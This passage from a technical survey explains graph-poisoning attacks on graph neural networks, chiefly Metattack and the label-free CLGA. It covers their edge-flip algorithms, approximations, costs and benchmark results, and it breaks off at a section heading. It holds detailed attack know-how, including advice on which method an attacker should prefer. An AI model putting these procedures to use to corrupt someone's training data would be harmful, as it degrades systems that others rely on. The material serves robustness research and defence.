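Step 1 uses Nettack's surrogate, except that Metattack keeps the softmax. The pseudo-labels in step 2 come from the original graph and never change. Meta-Train does not use them, so it can start at step 3.

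Steps 3 and 4 train a new surrogate from scratch for every flip, because earlier flips change what a model would learn. Descriptions of the method sometimes get this wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), which uses Metattack to poison these models' input graphs, describes the inner training as using the original graph. In the published algorithm, only the model that supplies the pseudo-labels trains on the original graph.

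The score in step 6 is

$$S(u,v) = \frac{dL}{da_{uv}} \cdot (1 - 2a_{uv}),$$

where $a_{uv}$ is the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix. For an absent edge, the factor is 1 and the score equals the meta-gradient. For an existing edge, the factor is −1, because the only possible change is downwards. If an absent edge has a meta-gradient of 0.25 and an existing one has −0.4, their scores are 0.25 and 0.4, and the attack removes the existing edge. In the worked example, the score of the new edge is 0.25. Once the edge is there, its meta-gradient is 0.5 and its score −0.5, so the attack leaves it alone.

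The paper's main text has the attacker minimise the negative of the classification loss, but then selects the flip with the highest score. Taken literally, this would choose the flips that most help the classifier. The pseudocode has the correct sign for an implementation because it differentiates the classification loss directly.

Metattack adds or removes one whole edge at a time because an ordinary gradient step would give almost every pair of nodes a small fractional edge. Unlike PGD, it never uses fractional edges.

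Step 7 allows only flips that leave every node with at least one edge and pass Nettack's test on the degree distribution. The test needs neither labels nor features. Meta-Self did similar damage on CiteSeer with and without the test, and Zügner and Günnemann recommend always applying it.

The algorithm needs the known labels, because without them there is no training loss to minimise in step 4, but it never uses the true classes of the unlabelled nodes. The surrogate uses X in every prediction, but only through the product XW, and the attack treats X as a constant.

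An attacker could also change X by scoring features the same way as edges. Zügner and Günnemann tried this on CiteSeer, where each feature is 0 or 1, with a combined budget of 10%. The GCN's error rate was 37.2% when the attack could change both edges and features, and 38.6% when it could change only edges. They attribute this to a feature change using as much of the budget as an edge flip while probably doing less harm.

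### Cheaper approximations

The simplest way to reduce computation is to drop the part of the meta-gradient that passes through training. The attacker still trains the surrogate for T steps, but then takes the ordinary gradient with the weights fixed. Zügner and Günnemann call this the first-order version and use it as a baseline. It would give the edge in the worked example a score of zero.

Their own approximation also avoids differentiating through training, but it takes an ordinary gradient at every training step and adds them up:

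$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \lambda\, \nabla_A L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\tilde{\theta}_t}(A)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \nabla_A L_{\text{self}}\big(f_{\tilde{\theta}_t}(A)\big) \Big].$$

The tilde means that the calculation treats the weights at step t as constants. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the labelled nodes, and $L_{\text{self}}$ is the loss on the pseudo-labels. A-Meta-Train sets λ to 1, A-Meta-Self sets it to 0, and A-Meta-Both sets it to 0.5. The sum points in the direction that would have raised the loss most on average over the training run.

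In the worked example, A-Meta-Self fails for the same reason as the first-order version, because with the weight fixed, the test node's prediction does not depend on *a*. A-Meta-Train finds the edge because it uses the gradient at the labelled node, which is 0 before the training step and 0.25 after it. Adding gradients from the labelled nodes can therefore partly make up for ignoring the effect on the weights.

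The results on CiteSeer are consistent with this. With 5% of the edges changed, A-Meta-Train raised a GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 31.8%, while A-Meta-Self raised it only to 28.6%. On Cora-ML, the error rates under the two attacks were about equal, at 21.2% and 21.8%. A-Meta-Self did slightly worse than A-Meta-Both in every comparison on these two graphs, so Zügner and Günnemann left it out of their main experiments.

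### Time and memory

The attack computes a gradient for every pair of the N nodes at each of the surrogate's T training steps, so the time for one flip grows with T · N². A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 399 flips. At 100 training steps per flip, the attack runs 39,900 training steps and backpropagates through all of them.

Zügner and Günnemann give the memory requirement as N² + T · |θ|, where N is the number of nodes, T is the number of training steps, and |θ| is the number of weights. The N² term is for the gradients of all node pairs, and T · |θ| is for the weights at every training step. The approximations don't need to store those weights, so they require only N². Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle about 20,000 nodes.

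"Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning" tested the attack's scalability on PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, using A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps. Changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. A larger graph would require discarding unpromising node pairs before computing their gradients, which the paper left for later work.

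*Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta-Self took 172 seconds and used 21,993 MB of graphics memory on Cora with a 5% budget. The memory use is several hundred times what the formula suggests, since one N × N table for Cora takes up only about 25 MB. The software presumably stores many intermediate tables so that it can work backwards through training.

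The approximation saved memory in these tests but took longer. A-Meta-Self used 13,375 MB, about 40% less than Meta-Self, but took 692 seconds, four times as long. The pattern was similar on CiteSeer and PolBlogs. Liu and colleagues proposed a different attack that lets edges vary continuously, as PGD does. On Cora, it needed 15 seconds and 1,563 MB but did somewhat less damage, leaving a GCN with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for Meta-Self.

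### Results with 5% of the edges changed

Zügner and Günnemann tested Metattack on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs. They randomly split each graph's nodes into labelled and unlabelled sets five times, and ran every attack on each split. They trained each victim model ten times on every changed graph. They trained the surrogate for 100 steps per flip, using gradient descent with momentum.

Metattack was tested on three kinds of victim model, none of which the attacker could see: a GCN; a Column Network (CLN), which also combines information from neighbouring nodes; and a logistic regression classifier trained on DeepWalk embeddings. The last was the hardest test of whether the flips transfer, because DeepWalk works so differently from the surrogate.

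The table shows the GCN's error rate in percent on the unlabelled nodes. The last column ranks the attacks by their damage, averaged over all nine combinations of graph and victim, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| DICE, with all true labels | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
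| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 | 4.7 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 | 3.2 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 2.3 |
| Metattack with true test labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 | 2.0 |

Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate by almost half on Cora-ML and more than tripled it on PolBlogs. PolBlogs has no node features, so the attack does not need informative ones to work.

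The first-order version of Metattack had almost no effect, although it uses the same surrogate, labels and features as the full attack. Most of the full attack's strength must therefore come from the part of the gradient that runs through training. DICE did much less damage than Meta-Self, even though DICE used the true class of every node.

The damage depends strongly on the budget. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate only from 16.6% to 17.0% on Cora-ML, but from 6.4% to 11.4% on PolBlogs. With 10% changed, the error rates were 34.5% on Cora-ML, 38.6% on CiteSeer and 26.1% on PolBlogs. With larger budgets, the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML eventually fell below 50%.

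Meta-Self's lead over Meta-Train did not hold at 10%. Meta-Train did more damage to the GCN on Cora-ML (37.3%) and PolBlogs (28.7%) but less on CiteSeer (31.8%), and its average rank was slightly better (2.6 against 2.8). An attacker can therefore do serious damage without pseudo-labels, using only the labels of 10% of the nodes.

Training the surrogate for more steps did not always strengthen the attack. With 10 steps instead of 100 and a 5% budget, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML to 29.7%, higher than in the main experiment. On CiteSeer and PolBlogs, the shorter training weakened the attack, with error rates of 29.9% and 17.4%.

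### Other victims and a later replication

The flips also harmed models unlike the surrogate, but less consistently. At a 5% budget, Meta-Self raised the CLN's error rate from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML and from 7.6% to 17.9% on PolBlogs. On CiteSeer, it barely changed the error rate of the classifier that used DeepWalk embeddings, which went from 34.8% to 34.6%. DICE raised that rate to 39.1%, and Nettack, applied to one randomly chosen node after another, raised it to 41.2%. Nettack was too slow to finish on the other two graphs within three days.

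On PolBlogs, the same kind of classifier's error rate rose from 5.3% to 59.0%. There are only two classes, so this is worse than guessing, and the classifier tended to put blogs in the wrong political camp. This could happen if the attack linked labelled blogs to the other side, which would place their embeddings among those of the wrong class. Later studies did find that Metattack's flips are concentrated around labelled nodes.

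But that figure may depend on details of the setup. Liu and colleagues repeated the test and found that DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs fell only from 95.5% to 92.2%. Their GCN results are much closer to the original ones. Meta-Self again did the most damage of Metattack's versions, lowering accuracy from 83.6% to 75.5% on Cora, from 71.8% to 66.9% on CiteSeer and from 95.0% to 76.4% on PolBlogs. On PolBlogs, it was the only version that beat DICE, which lowered accuracy to 86.9%.

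Small differences between attacks deserve some caution. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* re-evaluated other attacks, though not Metattack, and found that the way the victim model is trained can change their measured strength enough to distort comparisons.

### When the graph becomes a handicap

Zügner and Günnemann also compared the attacked models with a logistic regression classifier that used the papers' words but not the citations. The GCN and the CLN were both more accurate than this baseline on the clean CiteSeer graph, but less accurate than it after Meta-Self changed 5% of the edges.

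This comparison shows that node features help the defender, because a model that can rely on them when edges are corrupted loses less accuracy to an edge attack. PolBlogs has no node features, so models trained on it lack this protection.

### Bad weights, not just bad edges

A poisoned graph could lower accuracy by corrupting the weights learned during training or by distorting the model's predictions when it is run on that graph. To separate the two effects, Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then measured the accuracy of each set on both graphs.

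| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean graph | 85% | 52% |
| Predictions on the poisoned graph | 83% | 49% |

Running the clean weights on the poisoned graph lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points, while running the poisoned weights on the clean graph lowered it by 33. Restoring every original edge after training would therefore hardly have helped. The attack works almost entirely by corrupting the weights the model learns, as in the worked example, where the test node's own connections never changed.

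The result also explains why Metattack would make a poor evasion attack. A victim model trained before the edges changed would keep the weights it learned from the clean graph, and therefore nearly all of its accuracy.

It also casts doubt on a simpler account of how Metattack chooses edges. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, treated the effect of the graph on the trained weights as a constant. What remains of the meta-gradient for a pair of nodes (u, v) is then proportional to

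$$(\text{prediction} - \text{label}) \cdot \frac{\partial (\hat{A}^2 X W)}{\partial a_{uv}}.$$

The entries of $\hat{A}^2$ have the nodes' degrees in their denominators, so they change most when an edge touches nodes with few neighbours. The authors concluded that Metattack, like Nettack, favours such nodes and tends to create common neighbours. But their simplification amounts to using the first-order version, which raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML by only 0.6 percentage points. The formula therefore describes part of the gradient, but apparently not the part that causes most of the increase in error.

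### Which edges the attack changes

On Cora-ML, about four in five of Meta-Self's flips were additions. The table shows how the flips were divided, using the nodes' true classes.

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Additions between classes and removals within a class make up 86.7% of the flips and lower homophily, as the theory in the first section would suggest. The other 13.3% raise it. The weakness of DICE shows that the direction of the flips alone cannot explain Metattack's strength.

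Zügner and Günnemann looked for other patterns that might help a defender spot the added edges. They compared added and original edges on three measures: how far apart the two nodes were without the edge, how many neighbours each node had, and how often the shortest paths between other nodes ran along the edge. No measure clearly separated the two groups, though the attack had a slight tendency to join nodes that were far apart and had few neighbours. They did not establish what makes these edges so harmful.

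The changes may be easier to detect than these comparisons suggest, because an attack can pass the test on the overall degree distribution and still leave traces in the structure around a node. *DeepInsight* trained a classifier to recognise attacked examples from this local structure. Using only the most informative of 17 structural measures, the classifier reached an accuracy of around 0.9 for Metattack.

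### Seeing only part of the graph

In the main experiments, the attacker knows all edges and features. Zügner and Günnemann also tested an attacker who sees only 30% of the nodes, about 840 in Cora-ML. To build this subgraph, they started from the labelled nodes and added randomly chosen neighbours until it reached that size. They ran the attack on the subgraph, then copied its edge flips into the full graph before training the victim models.

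With a budget of 10%, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. A-Meta, the approximate version, did about as well, at 21.4%. On CiteSeer, the full meta-gradient raised the GCN's error rate only from 28.5% to 28.7%, but A-Meta raised it to 30.9%. Either version raised the CLN's error rate there from 28.3% to 31.4%.

An attacker with limited access can still do some harm, though far less. However, the experiment restricted only the attacker's knowledge of edges and features. The subgraph always included every labelled node, so the attacker had as many labels as before.

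### Pseudo-labels compared with true labels

For the last row of the main results table, Zügner and Günnemann gave Meta-Self the true classes of the unlabelled nodes, which it normally guesses. This run, which they call the oracle, shows how much the attack loses by guessing. They use it only as a reference, since no real attacker would have this information.

True labels did not always make the attack stronger. On Cora-ML, the GCN's error rate was 21.0% with true labels and 24.5% with pseudo-labels, a gap well outside the margins of error. On CiteSeer, the two rates were nearly equal. On PolBlogs, the error rate was higher with true labels, at 25.6% compared with 22.5%. Over all nine combinations of graph and victim model, the attack with true labels was ahead in five and had a slightly better average rank, 2.0 compared with 2.3.

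This is surprising because many of the pseudo-labels must have been wrong. If the surrogate is about as accurate as a GCN on the clean graph, it mislabels roughly one node in six on Cora-ML and more than one in four on CiteSeer.

The cross-entropy loss may explain this. Its gradient is steepest for nodes that the model already misclassifies, because the difference between prediction and label is largest there. With true labels, the attack may use edge flips to make wrong predictions worse, which raises the loss without adding errors. With pseudo-labels, nearly every node counts as correct at the start, so more of the budget goes to nodes whose predictions can still change. Later attacks replaced the loss partly to avoid this problem.

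The value of true labels also seems to depend on the budget. With 1% of the edges changed, the oracle had a worse average rank than Meta-Self (3.5 against 2.7). With 10% changed, it did more damage than Meta-Self in all nine combinations and had the better average rank (1.4 against 2.8). Its advantage against the GCN was still small, at 0.3 percentage points on Cora-ML, 1.5 on CiteSeer and 2.8 on PolBlogs. The largest gap was for DeepWalk on Cora-ML, where the error rate was 44.0% with the oracle and 37.0% with Meta-Self.

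## CLGA, 2022: an attack that uses no labels

Metattack needs labels because its surrogate is a classifier. A graph contrastive model learns an embedding for each node without labels, and its owner can later use the embeddings to classify nodes, predict missing links or find clusters. Zhang and colleagues developed CLGA to test how well such models withstand poisoning. They objected that most existing attacks "heavily rely on labels". Such attacks can test a contrastive model only when labels exist and the attacker knows how the embeddings will be used. The earlier attack on DeepWalk needed no labels, but it used a matrix specific to DeepWalk. CLGA instead attacks the loss that contrastive models minimise.

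### The contrastive loss

Training begins with two randomly altered copies of the graph, called views. Each view lacks some of the edges, and one or both have some features masked, which means set to zero. A GCN called the encoder then computes an embedding for every node in each view, using the same weights for both. Write $u_i$ for node i's embedding in the first view and $v_i$ for its embedding in the second. Training tries to make these two similar to each other and different from the embeddings of all other nodes. For node i, the loss is

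$$\ell(u_i, v_i) = -\log \frac{e^{s(u_i, v_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(u_i, v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s(u_i, v_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s(u_i, u_k)/\tau}}.$$

The function s passes both embeddings through a small extra network and takes the cosine of the angle between the results, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The numerator compares node i with its own copy in the other view. In the denominator, the first sum compares it with every other node in the other view, and the second with every other node in its own view. The temperature τ, usually 0.4 in tests of CLGA, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The full loss is an average over all N nodes, with each view taking a turn as the starting point:

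$$L = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ \ell(u_i, v_i) + \ell(v_i, u_i) \big].$$

Take a graph of three nodes in which node i has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to each of the four embeddings of the other two nodes. With τ = 0.4, its loss is

−log(9.49 / (9.49 + 4 × 1.28)) ≈ 0.43.

An attacker can raise this loss in two ways. Lowering the node's similarity to its own copy from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the loss to 0.90. Increasing the node's similarity to one of the other embeddings from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the loss to 0.88.

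In *Edge Self-Adversarial Augmentation Enhances Graph Contrastive Learning Against Neighborhood Inconsistency*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that small attacks mostly work by making a node's two copies less similar. They trained a contrastive model on views altered to raise its loss. The part of the loss that compares a node with its own copy fluctuated throughout training, while the rest settled smoothly. They also offer a proof, but it assumes that every step of the attack makes each node less similar to its original copy, which is most of what they want to show.

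### From the loss to a flip

CLGA looks for the changed graph on which the contrastive loss remains highest after training:

$$\max_{A'} \; L\big(f_{\theta^*}(A_1, X_1),\, f_{\theta^*}(A_2, X_2)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(f_{\theta}(A_1, X_1),\, f_{\theta}(A_2, X_2)\big), \quad \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

Here $(A_1, X_1)$ and $(A_2, X_2)$ are random views of the changed graph. The problem has the same two levels as the general poisoning problem in the first section, but neither level uses labels.

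The attack makes one flip at a time:

1. Train a new encoder on the current graph by minimising the contrastive loss.
2. Draw a pair of random views and compute the loss with the trained encoder.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each view's adjacency matrix, and add the two tables of gradients together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K pairs of views, adding all the gradients into one table.
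5. Go through the node pairs in order of absolute value, and flip the first one whose gradient points in a possible direction. A positive value calls for adding a missing edge, and a negative value for removing an existing one.
6. Freeze that pair so that no later round can flip it back, then return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

CLGA retrains the encoder after every flip, as Metattack retrains its surrogate, but step 3 treats the trained weights as constants and so ignores how a flip would have changed them. The first-order version of Metattack does the same, and it had almost no effect on a GCN. CLGA may avoid this problem because every node is a training node in contrastive learning, and its loss covers them all. In the worked example for Metattack, the gradient at the training node was enough to identify the harmful edge even with the weight held fixed.

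### Why CLGA adds the gradients

The two views differ at random, which can produce large gradients unrelated to an edge's importance. Suppose an edge survives in view 1 but not in view 2. Strengthening it in view 1 would make the views differ more, which raises the loss, so its gradient there might be +0.8. Restoring it in view 2 would make the views more alike, so its gradient there might be −0.8. Adding the two gradients gives zero.

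The table shows this edge with three other invented node pairs.

| Node pair | In the current graph | Gradient in view 1 | Gradient in view 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Edge, missing from view 2 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| b | No edge | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| c | Edge | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| d | Edge | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Pair c has the largest sum, but its positive sign means adding an edge, and c already has one, so CLGA skips it and adds an edge at pair b. An attacker who used only view 2 would have removed the edge at pair a, even though view 2 does not contain that edge.

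Using K pairs of views reduces the remaining randomness, because accidental differences tend to cancel out over many draws. The sum is still an approximation, because CLGA counts the gradient from view 2 even though removing the edge at pair a from the graph would leave this particular view 2 unchanged.

### Time and memory

The full version of Cora has 5,278 edges, so a 5% budget allows about 264 flips, and CLGA trains a new encoder for each one. The instructions in the *Official implementation of Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* set each training run to 3,000 epochs, or passes over the graph, for a total of about 792,000. Metattack's main experiments used 100 training steps per flip. Users who want a faster run of CLGA can reduce the number of epochs, according to the instructions.

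CLGA's memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, because the attack needs a gradient for every pair of nodes. A table of these gradients takes up about 29 MB for Cora's 2,708 nodes and would take up 40 GB for a graph of 100,000 nodes. The loss also compares every node with every other, and Chen, Wei and colleagues identify these comparisons as the main computational burden of attacking it. Unlike Metattack, CLGA does not have to store the training steps and work backwards through them.

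### What the attack takes as input

None of the six steps uses labels. The encoder trains without them, the loss compares nodes only with one another, and the choice of flip depends only on the gradients and the current edges.

Labels could still influence CLGA indirectly through the settings of its surrogate model, such as the share of edges to drop. The surrogate is GCA, a contrastive model that tends to keep the more important edges when it creates views. *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Zhu, Ai and colleagues, 2023) lists GCA among the models whose designers used labels to tune such settings. This dependence is minor because an attacker without labels can use published values.

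The feature matrix X is harder to do without, because the GCN encoder takes node features as input and feature masking needs features to mask. On PolBlogs, Zhang and colleagues used random numbers as each blog's features for both purposes.

### Results against a contrastive model

Zhang and colleagues poisoned each graph, trained GCA on it, and fitted a logistic regression classifier to the resulting embeddings. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent with 1%, 5% and 10% of the edges changed. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. *MCGCL* (Zhang, Qin and Zhang, 2024) reprints these figures to compare them with its own attack.

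| Attack | Uses labels | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | yes | 75.9 / 69.3 / 61.7 | 59.2 / 39.9 / 29.5 | 82.1 / 80.4 / 80.1 |
| PGD | yes | 76.8 / 75.9 / 74.0 | 61.0 / 62.0 / 60.6 | 81.0 / 80.1 / 79.9 |
| Min-max | yes | 76.2 / 72.2 / 61.7 | 63.0 / 52.5 / 56.2 | 80.2 / 79.1 / 79.9 |
| DICE | yes | 77.1 / 76.4 / 72.4 | 62.6 / 57.7 / 52.5 | 81.1 / 78.5 / 73.9 |
| DeepWalk attack | no | 74.9 / 77.1 / 76.7 | 64.4 / 64.5 / 66.1 | 81.9 / 80.4 / 78.9 |
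| CLGA | no | 73.2 / 71.9 / 68.1 | 63.7 / 59.1 / 53.7 | 80.9 / 79.4 / 77.3 |

CLGA did more damage than the other label-free attack in all nine comparisons. It also beat Metattack in four of the nine, including all three on PolBlogs, where the features were random numbers. But on CiteSeer, Metattack was far stronger, and even DICE did slightly more damage than CLGA at every budget.

The paper's tables do not give GCA's accuracy on the unchanged graphs, so they do not show how much each attack lowered it. Other papers report about 82% for GCA on clean Cora, but under different conditions. The clean accuracy here was probably lower, because DICE does little harm when it changes 1% of the edges, and accuracy after that attack was 77.1%. If the clean figure was a little above that, changing 10% of the edges with CLGA lowered accuracy by roughly ten percentage points.

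With 1% of Cora's edges changed, CLGA lowered accuracy to 73.2% and Metattack lowered it to 75.9%, but this difference is small compared with the apparent noise in these results. For example, accuracy under the DeepWalk attack was lower with 1% of the edges changed than with 5% or 10%.

CLGA also had an advantage in this test because its surrogate and the victim were the same kind of model. Metattack, PGD and min-max used a GCN classifier to choose their flips, which then had to transfer to a victim trained with a different method.

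The attacks differed much less on link prediction, which is measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen real edge above a randomly chosen absent one. With 10% of the edges changed, the AUC under CLGA and Metattack was 0.842 and 0.850 respectively on Cora, and 0.861 and 0.854 on CiteSeer. Labels seem to help Metattack less when the victim's task isn't classification. DICE did the most damage on PolBlogs, where the AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.856 under CLGA.

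### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues also trained a GCN classifier and DeepWalk on the poisoned versions of Cora. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, again with 1%, 5% and 10% of the edges changed.

| Attack | GCN | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 78.3 / 73.0 / 63.3 | 67.7 / 63.7 / 55.5 |
| DeepWalk attack | 82.4 / 79.0 / 79.5 | 68.3 / 64.4 / 62.8 |
| CLGA | 78.6 / 77.7 / 76.9 | 67.2 / 64.6 / 63.8 |

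CLGA and Metattack were about equally effective against the GCN at a 1% budget. Raising the budget to 10% lowered the GCN's accuracy by another 15 percentage points under Metattack, but by less than two under CLGA. An attacker who has some labels and expects the victim to be an ordinary classifier should therefore prefer Metattack.

The gap can't all be attributed to labels, though. Metattack's gradient also accounts for how each edge flip affects training, which CLGA's does not, and most of Metattack's strength came from that part. None of these experiments isolates the effect of labels by comparing two attacks that differ only in their loss.

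### A second comparison

Zhu, Ai and colleagues ran both attacks against eight contrastive models, including one they designed as a defence. Their results for GCA include accuracy on the clean graphs. Photo is a graph of photography products that customers often buy together.

| Graph | Clean | CLGA, 10% of edges | Metattack, 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.1% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| CiteSeer | 72.4% | 65.4% | 60.8% |
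| Cora-ML | 82.8% | 76.2% | 46.8% |
| Photo | 89.2% | 79.2% | 60.6% |

Metattack did more damage on all four graphs, although the victim was the model that CLGA uses as its surrogate. The effects differ greatly in size from those in the original tests. On CiteSeer, Metattack left GCA with 60.8% in these tests but only 29.5% in the original ones. Zhu, Ai and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes for training, while *MCGCL* describes a standard split with far fewer labelled nodes, which may account for part of the difference. The ranking of the two attacks on Cora and CiteSeer is more reliable than any single figure.

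The authors suggest that MVGRL held up well against CLGA because it does not train on the loss that CLGA attacks. Their other results do not support this explanation. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, MVGRL lost 5.0 percentage points, while GCA, which does train on that loss, lost 4.9. BGRL, which also trains on a different loss, lost 6.8. CLGA's edge flips thus seem to work about as well against other contrastive models as against its own surrogate.

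The paper also tests CLGA on clustering, which needs labels only to check the result. Normalised mutual information measures how closely the clusters match the true classes. On Cora it fell by 22% with 5% of the edges changed and by 41% with 20% changed.

### How CLGA finds harmful edges without labels

Zhu, Ai and colleagues counted the edge flips each attack made on Cora. The totals match a 5% budget on the graph's largest connected component, which allows 253 flips.

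| Flips on Cora, 5% budget | CLGA | Metattack |
|---|---|---|
| Added between classes | 232 | 248 |
| Added within a class | 18 | 3 |
| Removed within a class | 3 | 2 |
| Removed between classes | 0 | 0 |

On Cora, 93% of the edges CLGA adds join different classes, compared with 99% for Metattack, which uses labels. Random additions would reach about 86% if the seven classes were equal in size, because most pairs of nodes belong to different classes. CLGA therefore identifies classes better than chance, but less well than the comparison with Metattack suggests. Much of its high count of edges between classes comes from adding edges far more often than it removes them.

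Node features probably account for some of the rest. *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) analysed a simple GCN encoder and found that a new edge changes a node's embedding most when the node has few neighbours and the new neighbour's features differ from those of its existing neighbours. In a trained contrastive model, the largest gradients tended to fall on pairs of dissimilar nodes with few neighbours. In a citation graph, papers that share few words often belong to different subjects, so adding edges between dissimilar nodes would also tend to connect different classes. This can't explain the results on PolBlogs, where the features were random.

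Zhu, Ai and colleagues conclude that both attacks work by reducing homophily, but their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With 20% of the edges changed, CLGA had added 912 edges between classes and Metattack had added 914, yet GCA's accuracy was 71.8% under CLGA and 46.0% under Metattack. As with DICE, which edges an attack adds matters more than how many of them connect different classes.

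### Attacks since 2022

The most direct successor to CLGA is MCGCL, by Zhang, Qin and Zhang, which makes two changes. It adds momentum by including 0.85 times the previous round's accumulated gradients in each round's gradients, which smooths out random variation. Also, because a gradient can differ from the effect of a whole flip, MCGCL tries the 128 most promising flips one by one and keeps the one that gives the highest contrastive loss, instead of making the flip with the largest gradient.

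With 10% of the edges changed, GCA's accuracy on Cora was 65.0% under MCGCL, compared with 68.1% under CLGA. MCGCL's advantage was smaller on CiteSeer (52.1% against 53.7%) and PolBlogs (75.7% against 77.3%), and CLGA was the stronger attack on Cora at a 1% budget. Momentum alone lowered accuracy on Cora to 65.1% at the 10% budget, which is nearly all of the improvement. Zhang, Qin and Zhang copied CLGA's results from the original paper instead of rerunning the attack, so gaps this small could partly reflect differences between the two sets of experiments. MCGCL was still much weaker than Metattack against a GCN, whose accuracy was 74.3% under MCGCL and 63.3% under Metattack.

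Like CLGA, *PAGCL* (2023) takes gradients from contrastive views, but it adds nodes to the graph and poisons the feature matrix, which CLGA cannot do. *VGFL-SA* (2025) adapts CLGA's flip rule to vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different data about the same nodes and train a model together. It creates its views by changing edges based on how many neighbours each node has and by shuffling features. It needs no labels, but it needs the features held by the organisation whose data it poisons.

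*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) combines the two approaches by adding a contrastive loss on unlabelled nodes to a surrogate that still learns from labelled ones. GCBA, a baseline in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (2024), instead plants a backdoor in a contrastive encoder so that attaching a small trigger graph changes the model's output. It requires examples of the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

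Research on defences also draws on CLGA. *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* adds up gradients from two views, much as CLGA does, to create difficult examples for training a more robust model. *EdgePruner* (2023), which removes suspicious edges from poisoned graphs, cites CLGA as evidence that contrastive models need such defences. The defence by Zhu, Ai and colleagues learns to drop edges between nodes with dissimilar features. When CLGA had changed 20% of Cora's edges, this defence reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for GCA.

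Peng and Xu (2026), in *Unsupervised graph poisoning via augmentation-free cluster contrast*, argue that the random views make the gradients biased as well as noisy, so adding up more gradients cannot fully solve the problem. Their attack uses the original graph instead. It sorts the nodes into clusters and uses these as pseudo-labels, which, unlike Metattack's, require no real labels. It then looks for edge flips that make each cluster less consistent and move nodes away from its typical member. It flips several edges per round, choosing structurally independent ones so that their effects do not interfere, and so spends less time on retraining than CLGA. Peng and Xu report that it consistently does more damage than existing label-free attacks.

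## Why Metattack's changes gather around labelled nodes: findings of 2023 and 2024

CLGA and Metattack both mostly add edges between classes, yet Metattack does far more damage with about the same number of these edges. One reason may be that nearly every edge Metattack adds or removes involves a labelled node.

*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) found early on that Metattack, with a budget of 20% of Cora's edges, made more flips between labelled nodes than there had been edges between them. Two later papers counted flips at a budget of 5%, with 10% of the nodes labelled. The Cora counts below come from *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The CiteSeer counts, averaged over several runs, come from *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon,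 In and colleagues).

| Attack | Graph | Two labelled nodes | One labelled, one unlabelled | Two unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Cora | 13 | 238 | 2 |
| Metattack | CiteSeer | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | Cora | 70 | 172 | 3 |
| PGD | CiteSeer | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

If an attacker chose pairs of nodes at random, about 81% of the pairs would consist of two unlabelled nodes. Metattack concentrates its flips around labelled nodes, so a budget of 5% of all edges is large relative to the number of edges in that part of the graph. On CiteSeer, its flips between labelled and unlabelled nodes equal 29% of the number of edges originally between those two groups.

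Yoon and colleagues describe the gathering as specific to attacks that use meta-gradients, but the results in the two PGD rows differ, probably because of the choice of loss. When Li and colleagues used PGD to raise the loss on Cora's labelled nodes, 99.8% of the edge flips involved at least one labelled node. When they used it to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using pseudo-labels, 74% of the flips were between two unlabelled nodes.

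Metattack is harder to explain, because the version in these counts is Meta-Self, which also raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes.

### How training draws the flips to labelled nodes

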